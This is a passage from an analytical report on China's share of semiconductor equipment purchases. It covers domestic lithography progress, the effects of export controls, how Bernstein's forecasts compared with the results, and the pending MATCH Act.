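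An 18% share would be much easier to reach in a count of machines. China's €8.1 billion was about two thirds of ASML's DUV revenue. If China also took two thirds of the 279 DUV machines that ASML sold, it received about 186. Chinese companies would then need to sell about 41 machines to have 18% of the total, excluding machines from Canon and Nikon. They might reach that number with cheap i-line and packaging machines.

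The 18% might instead describe only mature processes. In December 2025, TrendForce put the domestic share of polishing, ion implantation and lithography tools at roughly 10% to 25%, mainly for simple products such as power chips and sensors, and put advanced lithography near zero. Either way of counting would also explain how Anue's series could be at about 12% in 2022 when Nikkei found less than 1% two years later, but the 18% still wouldn't be comparable with the purchase shares from Bernstein and Yole.

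### The overall share without lithography

ASML's $9.1 billion is about 18% of Bernstein's total for tool spending in China. Without it, Chinese makers account for $10.5 billion of $40.6 billion, or about 26% of purchases, compared with 21% when lithography is included. Even 26% is well below the China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of 35%.

The overall share of Chinese-made equipment can also rise without any progress in Chinese lithography, if China buys fewer foreign lithography machines. ASML expects China's part of its revenue to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). If ASML's sales reach the middle of its guidance and systems still make up three quarters of them, China's purchases of ASML systems would fall by nearly $3 billion. With everything else unchanged from 2025, that would raise Bernstein's estimate of the overall share by more than a percentage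 point.

### The immersion machines of 2026

In July 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT during 2026. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

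Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders, RMB 7 billion of registered capital and no website. Its engineers come from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei whose immersion prototype SMIC had been testing since 2025. Reuters attributed the company's role to one unnamed source, who also said that the machine needed further testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

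China is making immersion machines in small volumes, though Reuters and The Information both call this mass production. ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to expand its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that fabs can rely on for thousands of wafers.

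Even so, 20 machines would noticeably raise the domestic share of lithography because it is so low. They would be worth about $1.8 billion at ASML's price of about $90 million each, or about $0.9 billion at half that price. The size of the increase would depend on how much fabs in China still spend on imported lithography machines.

| Foreign lithography purchases | 20 machines at $90m each | 20 machines at $45m each |
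|---|---|---|
| $9.1bn, as in 2025 | 17% | 9% |
| $6.2bn, ASML's outlook for 2026 | 23% | 13% |

The effect on the overall share would be smaller. Goldman Sachs expects spending on wafer fab equipment in China to reach $53 billion in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). On that basis, twenty machines would add 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points. Because Chinese toolmakers record their sales late, much of this increase might not appear in the figures until 2028. Suppliers' delays have already slowed production in 2026, and fabs may reject some machines or use them only for tests.

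Bank of America and Goldman Sachs expect little harm to ASML in the near term. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) reports Bank of America's estimate that ASML would lose 2.4% of its sales even if China met its 2027 target in full. Based on ASML's 2025 sales, that is about €780 million, the price of ten immersion machines. The bank therefore seems to assume that every two Chinese machines would displace only one of ASML's, or that they would displace cheaper models. Goldman Sachs expects a limited effect because volume is low and yield is uncertain.

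### Do these machines overturn the forecast of the mid-2030s?

A month before the July report, the AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese immersion lithography machines capable of 7 nm production would reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. The machines in the report are a first batch that still needs testing, so they do not meet that standard, although ChinaTechNews presented the report as an embarrassment for the forecast.

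The forecast uses ASML's history to calculate two dates. The first is counted from the start of each industry. It took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, and adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The second is counted from each company's first KrF machine. ASML's came in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and adding 27 years to 2011, when SMEE's came, gives 2038.

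The other method compares products, treating Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC's 7 nm production followed three years later. On the same schedule, China would match the NXT:1980Di in 2033 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2036.

The July news changes this second estimate only slightly. The AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng's production model, due in 2027, to resemble a machine that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026, the same calculation gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before.

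ASML's pace may be a poor guide because it is a single example. Chinese firms know which designs worked, can study the foreign machines they own, and have hired former ASML engineers. AI may also speed up their software and simulations. But their component suppliers have much less experience, and their customers know less about advanced production than TSMC, Intel and Samsung did when they worked with ASML. The forecast discusses all these factors but quantifies none of them, so its range of dates is narrower than the real uncertainty.

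UBS is more optimistic about immersion machines. It thinks China could produce them in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce. UBS and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because producing the machines in high volume is easier than using them at large scale at 7 nm. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's 2015 roadmap set a 2025 target for domestic production of immersion machines. The first batch missed that target by about a year.

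### Chinese machines with foreign parts

The domestic share counts a machine's full price as Chinese if a Chinese company sells it, wherever the parts come from. Aishengna's machines contain mostly domestic parts, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). If Japan stopped exporting those parts, production could stop, even though every machine counts as fully domestic. The House committee has already recommended restricting exports of important toolmaking components to China.

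In November 2026, SMEE said that domestic suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines for wafer fabs, and that the equipment was moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The percentage could refer to the number of components or to their value. Which parts make up the remainder also matters, because a machine with an imported lens or laser would still depend on foreign suppliers for the hardest part. SMEE's record is another reason for caution. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that earlier rumours of Chinese advances, including 5 nm capability, proved false.

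A fully Chinese machine would still need photoresist. Chinese producers account for less than 1% of the supply of photoresist for KrF and ArF lithography, according to the AI Futures Project.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a state-run project with extensive help from Huawei had finished building an EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and the second-hand market, and about 100 recent graduates were reverse-engineering components.

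The AI Futures Project compares China's EUV prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. At the same pace, China would reach that stage in 2037–2039. Counting from the start of China's EUV effort instead gives 2038–2044. UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within the next decade.

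EUV machines hardly affect the domestic share. Chinese fabs cannot buy them from ASML, and no Chinese company sells them, so they add nothing to spending on either domestic or foreign tools. If ASML could sell them to China, fabs would spend more on foreign tools and the domestic share would fall, although the fabs could make better chips.

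## What has raised the share, and how good have forecasts been?

Chinese fabs buy more Chinese tools than they used to, partly because the state rewards them for it and partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. Analysts disagree about how much US export controls contributed. Bernstein predicted Chinese toolmakers' 2025 sales well but overestimated their market share, because fabs in China imported far more equipment than it expected.

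### The targets of 2015

China wanted to replace foreign chipmaking tools long before the United States restricted them. A 2006 government science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. In September 2015, a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the country's industrial strategy, set targets for equipment. Gregory Allen lists these targets in CSIS's 2024 paper on allied export controls.

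| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% domestic share of equipment for 90–32 nm | before 2020 | Very probably missed |
| 50% domestic share of 90 nm lithography machines | before 2020 | Missed; SMEE had only a prototype |
| 30% domestic share of equipment for 20–14 nm | before 2025 | Probably missed |
| Domestic production of immersion DUV machines | before 2025 | Missed; production began in 2026 |
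| Domestic production of EUV machines | before 2030 | One prototype so far |

There are no published shares for the two ranges of nodes, so those results are inferences. Bernstein's series implies that Chinese makers sold about $0.6 billion of tools in 2019. Even if all of them went to 90–32 nm lines, a 50% share would mean fabs spent only $1.2 billion of their $14 billion on those lines. The inference for 20–14 nm is based on the overall purchase share, which was just 16% in 2024, and on Chinese tools generally being weaker at finer nodes. AMEC was still verifying 14 nm equipment at SMIC in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026).

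In Allen's list, the 30% target applies only to equipment for 20–14 nm. Some accounts nevertheless compare it with the China Semiconductor Industry Association's 35% figure for 2025 and conclude that China beat its target.

### Why fabs began to buy Chinese tools

The state funded Chinese toolmakers early. The government's chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, bought a stake in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. But fabs still had little reason to buy Chinese tools, because they could improve their processes fastest with foreign machines. Lin and colleagues describe Chinese suppliers before October 2022 as backups, and a fab that helped one develop its tools was doing it a favour.

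The United States changed this in steps. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC. In December 2020 it restricted SMIC's purchases of American equipment for 10 nm and below, and in October 2022 it applied some controls to China as a whole. Chinese fabs making advanced chips now needed Chinese toolmakers to succeed, because otherwise they would eventually be unable to get the machines to expand.

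Lin and colleagues report that the leading fabs then gave Chinese toolmakers access to parts of their process that had been closed to them, and spent much more on testing Chinese tools. The fabs ran early prototypes on production lines and told toolmakers what to fix, which was feedback they had lacked. Some Chinese tools for mature logic chips now perform about as well as foreign ones and cost around 20% less, though others still have lower yields and are less reliable. Much of this evidence comes from Bernstein's conversations with companies in the industry, and toolmakers have an interest in describing their own products favourably.

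Fabs can also earn subsidies by buying Chinese equipment. Nexchip, a Chinese contract chipmaker, says the government pays certain subsidies if more than 50% of the equipment is domestic at 120 nm and older nodes, or more than 25% at 40 and 28 nm. Lin and colleagues think the government set these thresholds slightly above the actual shares. If so, the domestic share at the time was somewhat below 50% on the oldest lines and below 25% at 28 nm.

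Chipmakers that add capacity may face a stricter rule, which requires them to buy more than half of their equipment from Chinese companies, according to TrendForce, citing the Japanese site Newsswitch. China has not published such a rule, and fabs cannot have generally followed it in 2025. If most spending goes on new capacity, a 50% minimum by value would have raised the purchase share far above 21%. A minimum by number of machines would be easier to meet, but if foreign machines cost twice as much on average, a fab that buys equal numbers of each would still spend a third of its money on Chinese ones, well above 21%. Perhaps the rule is too recent to affect toolmakers' revenue, or officials exempt production lines for which there is no Chinese equipment.

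Memory chipmakers are the newest source of demand. A worldwide shortage of memory chips has brought CXMT and YMTC more customers and cash. Bernstein expects each company to start up one new fab in 2026 and two more in 2027, and expects both to move away from American toolmakers. This expansion came too late to explain the 21% for 2025, but current forecasts depend heavily on it.

### Did export controls speed up the change?

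Researchers at CSIS disagree. Allen argues that both the policy and the rapid growth came before the controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. He also points to solar cells and electric cars, where China advanced quickly although the United States imposed no controls. He thinks a technology's complexity predicts China's progress better than the controls on it.

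Allen accepts that controls made Chinese companies want domestic tools. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. But he distinguishes wanting domestic tools from being able to make them. He suggests the slower growth may have occurred because demand for Chinese tools was already near its limit by 2022, while the new controls cut toolmakers off from American parts and experts. Alternatively, stockpiled imports may have temporarily displaced domestic orders. He says the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

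Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell take the opposite view in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. They argue that the main effect of the controls was to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment, because fabs began to plan their purchases around what Chinese toolmakers could supply. Their figures for the domestic share are less convincing than this argument, because they seem to mix two measures. They give 10–15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The last two match the association's numbers, which probably count machines, while the 10–15% looks like a share of spending. Bernstein's series, which uses one measure throughout, rises only from 13% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

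Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich make a narrower argument in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, that Chinese fabs are deliberately replacing American tools with tools from China and from third countries such as Japan. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the study. The 2025 results fit the claim poorly, since America's Lam Research gained revenue in China while Japan's Tokyo Electron lost it. Replacing an American machine with a Japanese one also does not raise the domestic share.

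Bernstein's yearly figures favour Allen's account of the timing. The purchase share rose by nine percentage points from 2019 to 2022 and by eight from 2022 to 2025. Chinese makers' sales grew by about 80% a year in the earlier period and by just under 50% a year in the later one. Much of their 2022 revenue came from orders placed in 2021, before the October 2022 controls. But growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger, and stockpiling after 2022 inflated purchases of foreign tools, which held down the Chinese share. The figures also do not rule out an effect from the controls of 2018–2020.

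Comparing fabs would be a better test than comparing years. If the controls caused the change, fabs that lost access to foreign tools should have shifted their orders to Chinese makers faster after October 2022 than similar fabs that could still buy freely. This comparison requires order data by fab, type of tool and date. Chinese toolmakers have these records, but their published revenue figures don't include this detail.

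The limited evidence on whether the controls raised the share is mixed. Lin and colleagues attribute the gains before 2025 mainly to advanced logic and NAND memory, where the need was most urgent, and expect mature logic to catch up only in 2026. This suggests that the controls mattered. But the share also rose steeply in etch, where fabs could still buy most foreign tools, and it is lowest in lithography, where China has been unable to buy the best machines since 2019. Fear of losing foreign supplies probably raised demand for Chinese tools from about 2019, and the 2022 controls kept it high in advanced fabs. There is little sign that the controls made the overall share rise faster before 2025.

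### Bernstein's forecasts against the results

In spring 2025, Bernstein expected Chinese makers to take 27% of the market in 2025 and about 36% in 2026. By May 2026, it had lowered its estimate for 2025 to 21% and its forecast for 2026 to 26%. The May note also contains older versions of the same chart, which are undated but can be put in order by which years are marked as estimates.

| Version of the forecast | Market in 2025 ($bn) | Chinese sales in 2025 ($bn) | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Share in 2027 |
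|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest, with 2023 still an estimate | 38 | 9 | 25% | 33% | – |
| Spring 2025 | 36 | 10 | 27% | about 36% | – |
| First with 2024 final | 43 | 10 | 23% | 31% | 46% |
| Next revision | 48 | 11 | 22% | 29% | 42% |
| Last before May 2026 | 50 | 11 | 22% | 27% | 32% |
| May 2026 | 50 | 10.5 | 21% | 26% | 34% |

Bernstein's forecast of Chinese makers' sales hardly changed and was nearly right, but its forecast of imports was too low. In spring 2025 it expected about $26 billion of imports, and customs recorded $39.2 billion, about 50% more. If imports had matched the forecast, Chinese makers' sales of $10.5 billion would have been 29% of the market, slightly above the share Bernstein forecast.

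It was reasonable to expect imports to fall, because there were signs of stockpiling in 2024, and a Lam Research executive that year described years of "inventory stocking". But new fabs kept buying tools. Bernstein estimates that spending on tools for advanced logic rose from $10.6 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025. Fabs also had reason to keep stockpiling, though import figures do not show how many machines went into storage.

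The share can be a misleading measure of Chinese toolmakers' prospects. Between its first forecast for 2027 and the May 2026 version, Bernstein cut the expected share from 46% to 34% but raised the toolmakers' expected sales from $16 billion to $22 billion.

### Current forecasts and targets

Bernstein forecasts a purchase share of 34% in 2027 and 43% in 2028. Yole Group forecasts 39% in 2030, which is lower than Bernstein's figure for 2028. Yole assumes the share will rise by about three percentage points a year, slightly slower than its estimate for 2021–2025, while Bernstein assumes about seven points a year, twice the recent pace.

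Bernstein forecasts that Chinese toolmakers' sales will triple to $33 billion by 2028, growing about as fast as they have over the past three years. Their share rises faster than before because Bernstein also assumes that imports stay at $43–44 billion a year. If imports in 2028 were 50% above its forecast, as they were in 2025, the share would be 33% instead of 43%. The forecast also depends heavily on memory makers. Bernstein expects them to account for $26 billion of the roughly $27 billion rise in yearly spending on tools in China between 2025 and 2028.

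The 2026 import forecast could be wrong in the opposite direction. Bernstein expected imports of $43 billion for the full year, but imports in the first four months were 13% lower than a year earlier. To reach the forecast, imports in the remaining eight months would have to be about a fifth higher than in the same months of 2025. If imports stayed 13% down all year and Chinese makers sold the expected $15 billion of tools, the share would be about 31%, not 26%.

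The forecast of $15 billion in sales implies growth of 36% if Chinese makers sold $11 billion in 2025, or 43% if they sold $10.5 billion. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026. That range is too wide to confirm or contradict the forecast.

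Official and company targets are much higher than these forecasts but apply to less of the market. Beijing aims for 70% domestic equipment in mature processes by 2027, according to TrendForce. Bernstein expects fabs to spend $14.8 billion on tools for mature logic that year. Seventy percent of that would be $10.4 billion, about as much as Chinese toolmakers sold in total in 2025. The Nexchip thresholds also suggest that mature lines started well below 70%.

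Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC has its own 70% target for domestic tools, although its advanced memory still depends on foreign equipment. The goal is more realistic for YMTC than for a processor maker because YMTC's chips need a lot of etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest.

### What could change the forecasts

A pending US bill, the MATCH Act, could change them soonest. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restrict five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own rules to their companies.

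By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators had softened one provision, replacing an outright ban on companies such as ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission. The act was still not law on 5 December, but Congress expected to hold the final vote before its year-end recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch government calls the bill's reach unacceptable, and Germany, France and three other EU countries support the Dutch position (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*).

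A ban on DUV machines would raise the domestic share even if Chinese toolmakers sold no more than before. Bernstein forecasts a share of 34% for 2027. Removing about $6 billion of ASML machines from that forecast, the amount ASML expects to sell in China in 2026, would raise the share to about 37%. Fabs might stockpile machines before the ban took effect, which would lower the share at first. After the ban, fabs short of lithography machines would need fewer new etch and deposition tools, including Chinese ones.

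The act could also reduce what Chinese toolmakers can build. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers equipment "and components therefor". Chinese toolmakers have already lost legal access to American subcomponents, according to Allen, and the new immersion machines use critical parts from Japan. If Japan and Europe stopped selling such parts, Chinese toolmakers' sales could fall short of the forecasts for the first time in this record.

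Price competition is a slower threat. Hsiao found that gross margins at the listed toolmakers mostly did not rise with revenue in the first half of 2026, and that the two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Thin margins leave less money for research unless the state makes up the difference. Low prices also hold down Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases, because a fab that replaces a $10 million foreign machine with a Chinese one that is 20% cheaper adds only $8 million to Chinese sales.
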